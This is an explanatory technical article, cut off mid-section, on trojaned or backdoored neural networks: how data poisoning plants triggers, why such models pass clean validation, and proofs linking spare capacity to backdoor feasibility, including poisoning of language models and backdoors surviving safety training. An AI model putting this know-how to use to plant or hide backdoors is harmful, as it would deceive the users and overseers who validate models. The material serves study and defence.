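# Overparameterisation and hidden behaviours in neural networks: why trojaned models can match clean models on standard validation

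## Trojaned networks, spare parameters and the validation test

A trojaned neural network performs its intended task about as well as a clean one and misbehaves only when its input contains a particular feature chosen in advance, such as a sticker on a road sign or an odd phrase in an email. Researchers call the planted behaviour a trojan or a backdoor, interchangeably, and the feature that activates it the trigger. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, ran a programme on the problem in which test teams built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans, for others to inspect. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the programme's final report (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes trojans as dormant during normal testing. Standard validation can miss them partly because normal test data usually doesn't contain the trigger. Another reason, on the usual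 account, is that modern networks have far more parameters than their task requires, so they can learn a second behaviour without visibly performing worse on the first.

### Parameters, training and validation

A neural network is a function F(x; θ), where x is the input, such as the pixel values of a photograph, and θ is the network's many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. An image classifier outputs a probability for each class, and its answer is the class with the highest probability. The function is a stack of layers made up of units called neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the outputs of the layer below and applies a simple nonlinear function to it. A common choice is the ReLU, which replaces a negative sum with zero and leaves a positive sum unchanged.

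Training sets the parameters. An algorithm compares the network's answers with the right answers on a collection of labelled examples, and moves θ in small steps so as to reduce the total of a penalty L for wrong answers:

minimise Σ L(F(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ) over the training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ).

Only the training examples appear in the formula. The network's behaviour on other inputs depends on its design and the path that training takes, so its user needs to check it on fresh inputs. In standard validation, the user runs the network on labelled examples held back from training. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) specify in *Fine-Pruning* that these examples are separate from the training examples but come from the same distribution. The share that the network gets right is called its clean accuracy because the inputs carry no trigger.

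The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the hidden behaviour appears. If the attacker wants one particular wrong answer, the rate counts the triggered inputs that receive it. If any wrong answer will do, Liu and colleagues take one minus the ratio of triggered accuracy to clean accuracy. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a comparison of triggers across 11,120 backdoored image models, add the clean accuracy drop, which is how much accuracy a backdoored model loses on a clean held-out set compared with a clean model. A successful trojan has a high attack success rate and a clean accuracy drop close to zero.

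A network is overparameterised when it has more adjustable parameters than it needs to fit its training data, as is normal in image classification. Spare capacity is a model's ability to learn additional behaviour without changing its answers on ordinary inputs. A large surplus of parameters suggests spare capacity but does not measure it.

### How a trojan gets in

The attacker can add doctored examples to the training data (data poisoning), tamper with the training run, for instance by changing its settings, or edit the finished weights by hand. Someone who can get text or pictures into a dataset scraped from the web needs no contact with the developer, while editing weights requires only the model file. Reese and colleagues call data poisoning the most common route. They also list a rarer one, in which the attacker changes the network's architecture. The added components can then produce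 the hidden behaviour themselves, so the attack hardly depends on spare parameters.

Data poisoning adds a second sum to the training objective, over poisoned examples that carry the trigger and usually a wrong label. The training algorithm reduces both sums together, so the same procedure that teaches a network to recognise stop signs also teaches it to misread stop signs with a sticker on them.

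### BadNets

*BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) was the first demonstration of a trojan in a neural network. In its setup, a user sends a training set and a network design to an outside company and gets parameters back. The user accepts the model if its accuracy on a private validation set reaches a target. An attacker who could choose the design could combine three networks: one that gives normal answers, one that gives the attacker's answers, and one that detects the trigger and picks between them. Because the user has fixed the design, the attacker must instead make one ordinary network do all three jobs.

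Gu and colleagues first tried this on MNIST, a standard set of small grey images of handwritten digits, with a network of roughly 281,000 parameters. Honest training gave an error of 0.50% on clean images. The trigger was one bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner, which is dark in every ordinary MNIST image. The simpler attack relabelled triggered images of one digit as another digit, and the experimenters tested all 90 combinations. Clean error was at most 0.17 percentage points above the honest network's, and in some cases 0.05 points below it. Error on triggered images, measured against the attacker's labels, never exceeded 0.09%. A harder attack relabelled every triggered digit as the next one, so the network still had to tell all ten digits apart when the trigger was present. Clean error was then 0.48% and triggered error 0.56%. Clean error rose slightly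 as the share of triggered images in the training set grew.

The second case was a US traffic sign detector, built on a much larger network, that sorted signs into stop, speed-limit and warning signs. The triggers were stickers about the size of a Post-it note, and the attack was meant to make the detector classify a stop sign with a sticker as a speed-limit sign.

| Accuracy, % | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb picture | Flower picture |
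|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean signs, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean speed-limit signs | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

The trojaned network also classified a real stop sign near the researchers' office, with a yellow Post-it attached, as a speed limit sign with 95% confidence. In a variant where any triggered sign received a random wrong label, the trojaned network correctly classified 1.3% of triggered signs, while the clean network correctly classified 82.0% of signs with the same sticker.

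Gu and colleagues report that their attack lowered accuracy on clean traffic signs by less than one percentage point. That is true for two of the three stickers, but accuracy fell by 2.9 points with the bomb sticker and by 3.6 in the random-label variant. The averages also hide a fall of twelve points on clean speed-limit signs. With one network per sticker, some of this may be ordinary variation between training runs. Still, a user who checked each class against an honestly trained model might well have become suspicious. The attack was aimed at users who had only a target for average accuracy, and they would have seen nothing odd. When Liu and colleagues reproduced attacks of this kind on other tasks, a face recogniser kept 97.8% clean accuracy with an attack success rate of 100%, and a spoken-digit recogniser kept 99% with a success rate of 77%.

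### Networks that fit random labels

The best-known evidence that ordinary networks have room for hidden behaviours comes from an experiment unrelated to attacks. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) took CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 small training pictures in ten classes, and replaced every label with a random one, so that a network could fit the labels only by memorising them. A small version of Inception, a standard image network, with 1,649,402 parameters, or about 33 per picture, reached 100% accuracy on the random training labels and 9.78% on test pictures, which is about chance. Trained on the true labels with the same settings, it also fitted the training set perfectly, but got 85.75% of the test pictures right. On ImageNet, which has nearly 1.3 million training pictures and a thousand classes, a larger Inception network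 fitted 95.20% of random labels without any retuning. Networks also fitted pictures of pure noise, and random labels lengthened training only by a small constant factor.

Zhang and colleagues also proved that a two-layer ReLU network with 2n + d weights can give any outputs whatever to n examples, where d is the number of input values. The construction is short:

1. Choose a direction and project the examples onto it so that they fall at n different points along a line.
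2. Place the threshold of one unit just before each point. The leftmost example then switches on one unit, the next example two, and so on.
3. Set the output weight of the first unit to give the leftmost example its label, then that of the second unit to correct the next example, which leaves the first one alone, and carry on to the end.

For CIFAR-10, as Zhang and colleagues cropped it, this comes to about 102,000 weights, a sixteenth of what the Inception network has.

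*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) gives the current interpretation of the result, which is that deep networks do not form a simple class of models, even in an effective sense, yet generalise well on natural data. The experiments prove that a standard network has room for tens of thousands of unrelated answers, and a trojan should need much less, since it is closer to a single rule. But the network trained on random labels did not perform the ordinary task, so it does not show that a trojan can coexist with normal behaviour. The construction does not show this either, because each correction in step 3 changes the function for every input further along the line, including untested ordinary inputs.

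Zhang and colleagues also trained networks with only part of the labels corrupted. The networks fitted every such training set perfectly, and test error rose steadily with the share of corrupted labels. Arbitrary wrong labels on ordinary-looking pictures therefore reduce clean accuracy. A trojan presumably reduces it less because its wrong labels belong to inputs with a mark that the network can learn to recognise. A trojan also has to work on triggered inputs that were never in the training set, whereas a memorised label doesn't carry over to other pictures.

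A watermarking experiment comes closer to a trojan. In *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018) wanted owners to be able to prove that a model was theirs, so they trained networks on their normal data plus 100 abstract images with random labels. The networks learned all 100. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 93.81% with the extra images and 93.42% without them. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, it was 73.67% with them and 74.01% without, and on ImageNet it was 66.51% and 66.64%. One network could therefore learn both the arbitrary labels and the real task with almost no change in test accuracy. But 100 images is very few, and Adi and colleagues expect accuracy to drop if the set becomes too large. The images are also a fixed list, so the experiment doesn't show that a network can learn a trigger that works on any input.

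### Why the trojaned model passes

Two functions that agree on every ordinary input get the same score on any validation set of ordinary inputs, whatever they do elsewhere. This applies to a network with billions of parameters, and also to a spam filter with twenty hand-written rules and an added rule that lets through any message with a certain odd character. The validation set contains no triggers, so nobody sees the behaviour. This does not depend on the model's capacity, and a larger validation set of the same kind only gives a more precise figure for ordinary inputs. Gu and colleagues concluded from their digit experiments that validation on clean images alone could not detect the attack.

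Spare capacity helps explain why a trojaned network's ordinary answers stay right. Adding a rule to a list leaves the existing rules unchanged, but a network of fixed design uses one set of parameters for everything, so training it to react to a sticker could easily spoil its reading of speed-limit signs. If the network had no spare capacity, training would have to trade one behaviour against the other. Clean accuracy would fall, and the user could reject the model without ever having seen a trigger. *Excess Capacity and Backdoor Poisoning* (Manoj and Blum, 2021) describes learning two classifiers in one and defines a formal measure of the room for this, called memorisation capacity.

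The two reasons are easy to confuse because they usually hold at once, but they call for different remedies. Choosing better test inputs might, at least in principle, solve the problem of missing triggers. Using a smaller network would not solve that problem, and could help only if the trojan then lowered the clean score enough to be noticed.

### Three claims about capacity

Somebody who holds that overparameterisation explains trojans may mean any of the following:

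- spare capacity makes a trojan possible;
- a trojan needs spare capacity;
- more capacity makes a trojan easier to plant, or harder to remove.

Adi and colleagues assert that overparameterised networks can hold a trojan while still matching clean models, and treat this as a known weakness. Proving it requires showing that a network with spare capacity has some setting of its parameters that preserves the clean model's answers on ordinary inputs and gives the attacker's chosen output when the trigger is present. Whether training will find such a setting is a separate question, and BadNets is evidence that it often does.

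Whether backdoors require spare capacity depends on what spare capacity means. Liu and colleagues infer from the success of backdoors that the attacked networks have spare learning capacity. If that just means the ability to learn more behaviour without disturbing the ordinary answers, the inference is safe but nearly empty, because every trojan that preserves clean accuracy is an example. The claim has content only with an independent measure of capacity, and the obvious one, the ratio of parameters to training data, works badly for language models. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens (word fragments) of text per parameter. By that measure the models are underparameterised, yet 250 poisoned documents were enough to make each of them produce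 gibberish after a trigger phrase. Those documents total some 420,000 tokens, which gave even the smallest model over 1,400 parameters per poisoned token. It had ample room to learn the backdoor, although it was far too small to store its whole training set.

Direct measurements of storage may be a better way to estimate capacity. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) trained language models on synthetic sequences and found that they store 3.5 to 3.6 bits per parameter. This is a lower bound because training may miss the best solution. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used random labels and a different family of models and found about 0.8 bits per parameter. The estimates differ widely, but in both studies capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters.

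The evidence on the claim about degree is mixed. *Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026) studies poisoned models that write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. The average attack success rate rose from 78.63% at 0.5 billion parameters to 94.23% at 14 billion, which the paper attributes to a greater capacity to memorise. But larger models are better learners in many ways besides storage, so varying size doesn't isolate the effect of memorisation. Souly and colleagues found that the number of poisoned documents needed barely changed with size. At every size they tested, 250 documents worked and 100 did not. The share of training data needed therefore fell as models grew, since 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's text and 0.00016% of the largest's.

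Removing a backdoor could follow a different pattern from planting one. In their literature review, Reese and colleagues cite work on language models with planted backdoors. The backdoor behaviour survived later safety training best in the largest models.

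## Proofs that spare capacity makes a trojan possible

The BadNets experiments show that training can produce a trojaned model. They don't show whether a model can contain a trojan without losing any ordinary accuracy, or what it needs in order to contain one. Manoj and Blum answered both questions for classifiers with two labels by proving that an attack exists if and only if the model has spare capacity, in a sense they define. The proof uses some geometry and one standard result from learning theory, and an example with three coordinates illustrates most of it.

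### The attacker's problem

The domain is the set of all inputs the classifier will accept. Ordinary inputs follow a probability distribution over the domain and may never fall in large parts of it. For example, an image classifier accepts any grid of pixel values, but almost all such grids look like static. A rule h gives every input its true label, +1 or −1. Training picks a classifier from a model class, such as all the functions that one network design can compute. Manoj and Blum assume that h belongs to the model class, so a perfect classifier exists, and that each label covers at least 2% of ordinary inputs. They also assume that training uses empirical risk minimisation, meaning it returns a classifier with the fewest possible mistakes on its training examples.

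In this framework, a trigger is a patch function that takes an input and returns another, such as the same photograph with a sticker on the sign. The patch must preserve the true label h, so that h(patch(x)) = h(x) on ordinary inputs. A stop sign with a sticker is still a stop sign, so a classifier that reads it as a speed limit is wrong. Painting a speed limit over the sign would not count as a trigger, because "speed limit" would then be the correct label.

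The condition is easy to check for linear classifiers, which compute a weighted sum w·x of the input's coordinates and output its sign. Adding a fixed vector to every input does not change the true labels if the vector is perpendicular to the true weights or shorter than the margin, the distance from the boundary between the labels to the nearest ordinary input.

The attacker chooses a target label, a patch from an allowed set, and a number m, and then poisons the training set with m patched inputs from the other class, relabelled with the target. To succeed, the attack has to meet two conditions, however many clean examples the user has collected:

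- some classifier in the model class fits the clean and poisoned examples together without a mistake;
- with probability at least 1 − δ, the classifier that training returns gives the target label to at least a share 1 − ε of all patched inputs from the other class, including those outside the training set.

High accuracy on clean data needs no separate condition, because a classifier that fits a large enough clean set also does well on new ordinary inputs. Requiring a perfect fit also hides the attack during training, because the user sees zero training error, just as with clean data.

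### Features that the data never use

Suppose that a model computes a weighted sum of features of the input and answers with the sign. Ordinary inputs use only some of the features, and the others are always zero. The patch leaves the used features as they are and makes one unused feature non-zero, always with the same sign. Manoj and Blum prove that the attack then succeeds, and the heart of the proof is a classifier they write down directly:

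1. Start from the true rule's weighted sum, and let R be the largest size it reaches, positive or negative, on ordinary inputs.
2. Add the unused feature, with a weight whose sign favours the target label and which is large enough that the new term is at least 2R in size on every patched input.
3. On ordinary inputs the new term is zero, so every answer stays the same.
4. On patched inputs the old sum lies between −R and R, so the new term decides the sign and the classifier gives the target label.

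The bright corner pixel in the BadNets digit experiments is a feature of this kind.

An attacker does not need to know which features are unused. Take linear classifiers on d coordinates, with ordinary inputs confined to a flat subspace of s dimensions. A random direction has only about √(s/d) of its length inside that subspace, which is a tenth when s is 100 and d is 10,000. If that part is shorter than the margin, adding a random trigger does not change the true label, and the rest of the trigger lies outside the subspace that contains the data. Manoj and Blum proved that this works when d is of the order of s·log(s/δ)/γ², where γ is the margin. Manoj (2025), in *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science*, lowered the requirement to the order of (s + log(1/δ))/γ². In this setting, a larger surplus of dimensions does make the attack easier, because the attacker no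 longer needs to know anything about the data.

### A disc with and without a spare coordinate

Let the clean points be (x₁, x₂, 0), where (x₁, x₂) lies in a disc of radius 2 around the origin, and let the true label be the sign of x₁. The weights (1, 0, 0) are then a perfect classifier. The weights (1, 0, −1) give every clean point the same score, x₁, because the third coordinate is zero, so no test on clean points can distinguish the two classifiers. Adding the trigger (0, 0, 5) to a point leaves x₁ and the true label unchanged, but it changes the second classifier's score to x₁ − 5, which is never above −3. The second classifier therefore labels every positive point with the trigger as negative.

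Remove the third coordinate and use the trigger (0, 5). The true label still doesn't change, but the only way to react to the trigger is now through x₂, which clean points use. The classifier has to tilt its boundary, a line through the centre of the disc, by some angle θ. With weights (cos θ, −sin θ), a triggered point scores

x₁ cos θ − x₂ sin θ − 5 sin θ.

The first two terms together can reach 2, the radius of the disc. To turn every triggered positive point negative, 5 sin θ must be at least 2, so θ must be at least about 23.6 degrees. This tilt moves the boundary across two opposite wedges of the disc. If the clean points are spread evenly, the wedges contain 2 × 23.6/360, or about 13%, of them. The classifier now gets all of these wrong, which any reasonable validation test would catch.

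Training is also unlikely to produce this classifier. Tilting the boundary by a small angle of θ radians misclassifies a fraction θ/π of the clean points and correctly fits an additional fraction of about 10θ/π of the poisoned ones. A procedure that minimises mistakes will therefore leave the boundary where it is until there is about one poisoned point for every ten clean ones. The number of poisoned points the attacker needs thus grows with the size of the clean set, whereas with a spare coordinate it does not.

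A longer trigger gives a lower clean loss. With (0, 20) the tilt is 5.7 degrees and the clean loss is 3.2%, and with (0, 100) the loss is 0.6%. The attacker can make the loss arbitrarily small by moving triggered inputs further from the data, so an impossibility result must keep triggered inputs inside the domain to matter in practice. Manoj and Blum's result for linear classifiers does this by defining the domain as the region that the data fill.

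### Memorisation capacity

Manoj and Blum turn this kind of room into a number. Take the true rule h and a model class. The class can memorise k sets on top of h if there are k non-empty sets of inputs, with no overlap, such that for every way of assigning one label to each set, some classifier in the class

- gives all the inputs in each set the label assigned to that set, and
- agrees with h on ordinary inputs with probability one.

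The memorisation capacity is the largest such k, and it depends on which sets are allowed. For a trojan, the attacker's patches determine the sets. Each allowed patch gives one set, which contains all the patched versions of ordinary inputs from the class the attacker wants misclassified.

The second condition makes this a measure of spare capacity. It must be possible to give each set either label without changing the model's output on ordinary inputs, so an ordinary input falls in one of the sets with probability zero. The usual measure of a model class, its VC dimension, is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way, regardless of whether it labels other inputs correctly. Memorisation capacity can never exceed the VC dimension, since one point from each of k memorised sets gives k points that the class can label in every way.

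In the disc with a spare coordinate, a linear classifier agrees with h on clean points only if its weights are (1, 0, c), up to scale. A large positive c gives the triggered points one label and a large negative c gives them the other, so the capacity is at least one. It is no more than one, because labelling two sets independently would need four combinations of labels, and varying c produces at most three. The VC dimension is three. Without the spare coordinate, it is two and the capacity is zero.

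### Why one is enough

If the capacity is at least one for the attacker's sets, there is an allowed patch and a classifier in the class that gives the target label to every patched input and still agrees with h on ordinary inputs. That classifier fits the clean and poisoned examples together without a mistake. Training may return a different classifier, but that one will also make no mistakes on either group, because the minimum training error is zero.

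The rest follows from a standard theorem of learning theory. Take enough random examples from some source, and any classifier in the class that fits them all will, with probability 1 − δ, be wrong on less than a share ε of new examples from the same source. "Enough" is of the order of

(VC dimension + log(1/δ)) / ε.

Manoj and Blum apply the theorem twice, once to the clean examples and once to the poisoned examples, which they treat as a separate source. The first application gives high clean accuracy, and the second gives a high attack success rate.

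In the second application, the expression for the number of poisoned points doesn't include the size of the clean set. For the disc with a spare coordinate, with ε and δ both at 5%, it comes to about 120, before a constant factor. If the constant were one, the poisoned points would be 0.1% of a training set of 120,000 and 0.0001% of one of 120 million, with the same guarantee. Souly and colleagues similarly found that about 250 documents poison language models of very different sizes, but the theorem covers two-label classifiers trained to a perfect fit, so it can't be said to explain their finding.

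A capacity of k allows k triggers at once, each with its own target label. The number of poisoned examples per trigger then grows only with the logarithm of k.

### Why zero rules it out

The converse has a short proof by contradiction. Suppose the capacity is zero and an attack succeeds at every error level, however small. Consider all patched inputs from the class the attacker wants misread. The patch preserves the true label, so the true rule h gives these inputs their original label, while the trained classifier gives almost all of them the target label.

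- If ordinary inputs fall in this set with some positive probability, the trained classifier is wrong on nearly all of those ordinary inputs. Its clean error has a floor, and the attack fails once the required error is below it.
- If ordinary inputs fall in the set with probability zero, then h gives the set one label and the trojaned classifier gives it the other, and the two agree on ordinary inputs. The class can therefore memorise the set, which means that the capacity was at least one.

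In Manoj and Blum's framework, then, an attack exists if and only if the capacity is at least one. But this condition covers only trojans that cause no loss of clean accuracy. In the two-coordinate disc, consider a patch that moves every positive point to one fixed spot on the positive side, one degree from the boundary. All triggered inputs stay inside the disc. The capacity is still zero, yet tilting the boundary by just over one degree flips the spot's classification and misclassifies about 0.6% of the clean points. Few users would notice a loss that small. The attack doesn't meet Manoj and Blum's definition because a large enough clean set makes a perfect fit impossible, and because the number of poisoned examples would have to grow with the clean set.

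### Capacity depends on the data

Manoj and Blum work out the capacity in three cases. For linear classifiers on d coordinates whose data lie in an s-dimensional subspace, it is at least d − s. Each unused direction can carry its own trigger, and the classifier's weight along that direction sets the trigger's label without affecting the labels of other triggers.

Linear classifiers have zero capacity when the data fill a convex body, meaning a solid region without dents or holes. The proof assumes that the boundary passes through the origin and that every small ball inside the body has some chance of containing an ordinary input. Suppose a linear classifier agreed with h on ordinary inputs but flipped one positive point to negative. A straight line connects that point to an interior point that is truly negative. The classifier labels both ends negative, and its label can change at most once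 along a line, so it labels everything between them negative too. But part of the line runs through the positive interior, where the classifier was assumed to agree with h, so no such classifier can exist.

A sufficiently flexible model class can have spare capacity even when the data cover the whole domain. Suppose the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, all equally likely, and the model class contains every function that switches sign at most d times along the interval. If the true rule switches s times, the capacity is at least (d − s)/2, rounded down. For instance, suppose the true label is negative below 0.5 and positive above it, and the class allows three switches. A classifier can then follow the true rule everywhere except at the single point 0.7, where it answers negative. This exception uses two extra switches, and an ordinary input equals 0.7 with probability zero. A trigger that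 changes every positive input to 0.7 therefore makes the classifier answer negative. The trigger is artificial because it erases the rest of the input, but the example shows that unused dimensions are not the only source of spare capacity.

Whether a model has room for a trigger depends on how much freedom it has left after it classifies the data correctly, not on its number of parameters. The disc classifier with a spare coordinate has three weights and room for one trigger. A classifier on two coordinates with the score (u + v)x₁ + wx₂ also has three weights, but it has no room, because u and v act as a single weight. The disc classifier would lose its room too if ordinary points varied in the third coordinate, so the same model can have plenty of freedom left on one task and none on another.

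The last change also exposes a weakness in the definition. If measurement noise spreads the third coordinate evenly between −0.01 and 0.01, the data fill a thin solid disc and the memorisation capacity drops from one to zero. Yet the weights (1, 0, −1) and the trigger (0, 0, 5) still work on every positive point, and they misclassify only clean points whose x₁ lies between zero and the noise, which is about 0.16% of them. The capacity is therefore zero even though the attack works almost as well as before. In practice, spare capacity is a matter of degree, since real data rarely leave a direction exactly empty.

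### How many solutions a network has

These examples are mostly linear. Two results on neural networks are relevant to the same question. They come from the study of interpolation, where models fit their training data exactly.

In *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, Cooper (2018) proved that, for a network with p parameters and one numerical output, the parameter settings that fit all n training examples exactly form a smooth surface of dimension p − n. This may require an arbitrarily small change to the training labels. Fitting each example exactly imposes one equation on the parameters, F(xᵢ; θ) = yᵢ, which typically removes one dimension from the set of remaining settings. At a typical point on the surface, the training error curves upwards in n directions and is flat, to second order, in the other p − n. With b outputs, the dimension is p − bn (*The critical locus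 of overparameterized neural networks*, 2020).

For Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, ten outputs on 50,000 pictures give 500,000 equations, which leaves a solution surface of about 1.15 million dimensions. Adding 500 poisoned pictures would add 5,000 equations. If solutions remain, they form a surface with slightly fewer dimensions inside the clean one, so each still fits the clean training set perfectly. These figures only illustrate the counting, because Cooper's theorem covers smooth activations and squared error, while image classifiers usually use ReLUs and produce probabilities.

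The theorem also allows the surface to be empty, meaning that no solutions exist. Cooper showed that solutions do exist when the last hidden layer has at least as many units as there are training examples (50,000 for CIFAR-10). According to *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, most real networks are narrower than this, and solutions probably exist for them too, though the paper doesn't prove this. *Formalizing the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) suggests using the theorem's dimension count to extend its own bounds to networks with smooth activations.

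A large surface of solutions is limited evidence that a trojan is possible, because many points on it can compute the same function. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU unit and halving the weights out of it changes the parameters but not the function. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) shows that if a two-layer network with smooth activations has h more hidden units than it needs, its perfect solutions form a connected set made of flat pieces of dimension at least h, even when infinitely many examples cover the entire input space. With that coverage, every solution gives the same output on every input, so none of them can contain a trojan.

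The surface is also defined by the training examples, so two settings on it may disagree on ordinary inputs outside the training set. Memorisation capacity requires agreement on all ordinary inputs. The dimension count therefore shows that a network can fit poisoned examples without worsening its fit to the clean training examples, but it does not establish whether the validation score changes.

### Narrow spikes

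Work on benign overfitting addresses that gap by studying models that fit noisy training labels exactly and still predict well on new inputs. In *Mind the spikes*, Haas, Holzmüller and colleagues (2023) built such models as the sum of a smooth function that follows the real pattern and a set of very narrow spikes, one at each training point, that account for the noise. The spikes take up so little of the input space that new inputs almost never land on them. Each spike does the same job as the two extra sign switches that created the single-point exception at 0.7.

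Haas and colleagues tested a two-layer network with 20,000 hidden units on 15 training points on a circle, with noisy labels. With ordinary ReLU units, the network fitted the points but predicted badly between them because it joined them up too smoothly. They then added a tiny, fast oscillation to each unit's activation function. The new network fitted the same points with sharp spikes and came close to the best achievable error on new inputs. They could also separate its two components, since leaving out the oscillations gave back the smooth part.

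So a network can give arbitrary answers at isolated points with almost no effect elsewhere, but surplus parameters alone do not make this possible. Both networks had more than a thousand hidden units per training point, and only one overfitted harmlessly. Haas and colleagues proved that, for inputs with a fixed number of dimensions, a model that fits noise harmlessly must have large derivatives, meaning that its output can change very sharply. Infinitely wide ReLU networks don't meet this condition when training hardly alters their internal representation. These results concern predicting a number, and Haas and colleagues note that harmless overfitting is more common when choosing between two classes.

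A spike is also not enough for a trojan, because it stores one answer at one point, while a trigger has to work on any input that carries it. In the disc example, the trojan acts on a whole shifted copy of the data, far from the original, and one smooth change in the classifier covers all of it. An unused direction therefore suits a trojan better than a spike does, though a real network may well use something between the two.

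### Testing the assumptions

Manoj and Blum assume that the model class contains a perfect classifier, which is rarely true for real tasks, but the possibility result holds without that assumption. Suppose the best classifier in the class makes 30 mistakes on the clean training set, and the class has room to add a trigger to that classifier. The trojaned copy makes the same 30 mistakes on the clean set and none on the poisoned examples. No classifier can make fewer mistakes in total, since 30 is already the minimum on the clean set. Any procedure that minimises training mistakes must therefore return a classifier with exactly 30 clean mistakes and none on the poisoned examples. The guarantee about new ordinary inputs is weaker, because learning theory requires more examples when no classifier is perfect.

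The assumption about the training procedure matters more. Manoj and Blum show that a more careful learner can detect the poisoning. Suppose the learner requires every training point to score at least 1 on the side given by its label, and the weight vector to be no longer than 1/γ, where γ is the largest margin achievable on clean data. Clean data can meet both requirements. Now suppose the attacker's patch moves inputs by at most γ. With enough clean and poisoned examples, some point must score at least 1 on its true side before the patch and at least 1 on the opposite side after it. The patch has then changed the score by at least 2 while moving the input by at most γ, so the weight vector must be at least 2/γ long, twice the limit. The learner therefore cannot fit the training set, and this failure alerts the user that something is wrong.

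In the disc example, this depends heavily on the trigger. If we keep the spare coordinate but leave out ordinary points with x₁ between −1 and 1, the margin is 1 and the honest weights (1, 0, 0) have length 1. The trigger (0, 0, 1) requires the weights (1, 0, −3), of length 3.2, because it must move the point with x₁ = 2 to −1. The trigger (0, 0, 5) requires only (1, 0, −0.6), of length 1.17, and with (0, 0, 30) the length is 1.005. A length limit of 1.2 would catch the shortest trigger but miss the other two. The defence therefore needs a bound on the trigger's size and a good estimate of how long the weights would be on honest data.

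Most training penalises large weights instead of setting a fixed limit on their size, and it behaves quite differently. In *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks*, Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues (2025) studied linear classifiers that minimise half the squared length of the weight vector plus a multiple of the training loss. Suppose that the poison lies in a direction the ordinary data never use. The weight vector is the sum of a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, and its squared length is the sum of their squared lengths. Ordinary examples depend only on the perpendicular part and the poison only on the other, so the minimisation splits into two separate problems. The perpendicular part is exactly what clean training would have produced, so the poisoned model agrees with the clean model on every ordinary input. Training can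 lengthen the weight vector to fit the poison because there is no fixed limit on its length.

Peinemann and colleagues also prove that a single poisoned example can be enough to implant a trojan. When the data use every direction, the exact equivalence no longer holds, and they instead bound the clean risk, which measures how far the model falls short of the best possible predictor on ordinary inputs. The clean risk is at most n/(n − 1) times the same quantity on the slightly poisoned mixture, where n is the number of training examples. This factor is practically one for any sizeable training set, but the bound is useful only if the model does well on the mixture. In their experiments on image, text and tabular benchmarks, the attack succeeded 100% of the time with no visible loss on the ordinary task. They did not study whether filtering the training data would detect the poisoned example.

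Manoj and Blum's framework fixes the set of allowed patches in advance, and both the attacker and the learner know it. A capacity of zero therefore applies only to those patches. A classifier with zero capacity for small shifts of the input may have capacity for a coloured border, and nobody who deploys a real image classifier can list every mark an attacker might put on a picture. The possibility result is much less limited by this, since it needs only one patch that works.

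For neural networks, the proof is weakest in the step from "a trojaned classifier exists" to "training will return one". The number of poisoned examples it requires scales with the VC dimension. The two-layer network that Zhang and colleagues constructed can fit any labels on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 pictures, so its VC dimension is at least 50,000. For an attack that fails on at most 5% of triggered inputs, the formula then gives about a million poisoned examples, twenty times the size of the training set. In BadNets, poisoning part of an ordinary training set was enough for the network to learn the trigger. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that arguments of this type cannot explain why neural networks do well on new inputs. For the same reason, their theorem cannot explain why a network trained on a modest number of stickers responds to the sticker on signs it was never trained on.

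## Solvable models of training on poisoned data

Manoj and Blum's theorem shows when a model class has the capacity to learn a trojan. It does not show how strong a trigger must be for a model to learn it in training, or how much clean accuracy falls when ordinary data vary in every direction. Three papers from 2026 calculate both for models so simple that a formula gives the result of training.

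### Three clouds of points and one extra unit

Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks Is So Easy?*, start with two equally common classes of points, labelled +1 and −1. The points in each class are scattered around a centre with Gaussian noise. After a rescaling, the noise has standard deviation 1 in every direction, and the two centres lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance S from it. The best possible classifier puts its boundary halfway between the centres and gets a share Φ(S) of points right, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. For S = 1.5, this is 93.3%.

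The attacker takes a share π of the +1 points, moves each of them a distance A in a fixed trigger direction, and relabels them −1. The training data then form three clouds: the clean +1 points, the clean −1 points and a small poisoned cloud. If π is 1%, 0.5% of the whole training set is poisoned. The trigger direction is at right angles to the line between the centres of the two clean clouds, so the trigger doesn't move a point towards the other class. Ordinary points vary in this direction, but they don't vary in the spare coordinate of the disc example.

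The model computes the score

f(x) = w·x + (β/2)t² + c, where t = u·x,

and answers with its sign. Without the middle term it is a linear classifier. The middle term is one extra unit, which measures how far the input lies along a direction u and squares the result. Training chooses w, β and c to minimise the average squared difference between score and label, on an unlimited supply of data.

Seddik and Seddik compare two versions. The linear version has no extra unit and represents lazy training, in which a network's internal representation stays almost fixed and only the final weighted sum adapts. In the quadratic version, u points along the trigger, which represents feature learning, in which training adapts the representation to the data.

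### Why the poison switches the unit on

In clean data, t follows the same bell curve in both classes. Its square carries no information about the label, so training sets β to exactly zero and the unit stays idle. The poison adds a cloud centred at t = A in which every label is −1. Large values of t² now go with the label −1, and training makes β negative. When π is small,

β ≈ −πA² (1 + 2S²) / (2(1 + S²)).

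A triggered input has t close to A, so the unit changes the input's score by about (β/2)A², which grows as πA⁴. One factor of A² comes from the unit's learned weight and the other from its response to the trigger. The linear version can respond to the trigger only through an ordinary weight along the trigger direction. That weight is proportional to πA, so it changes a triggered input's score in proportion to πA².

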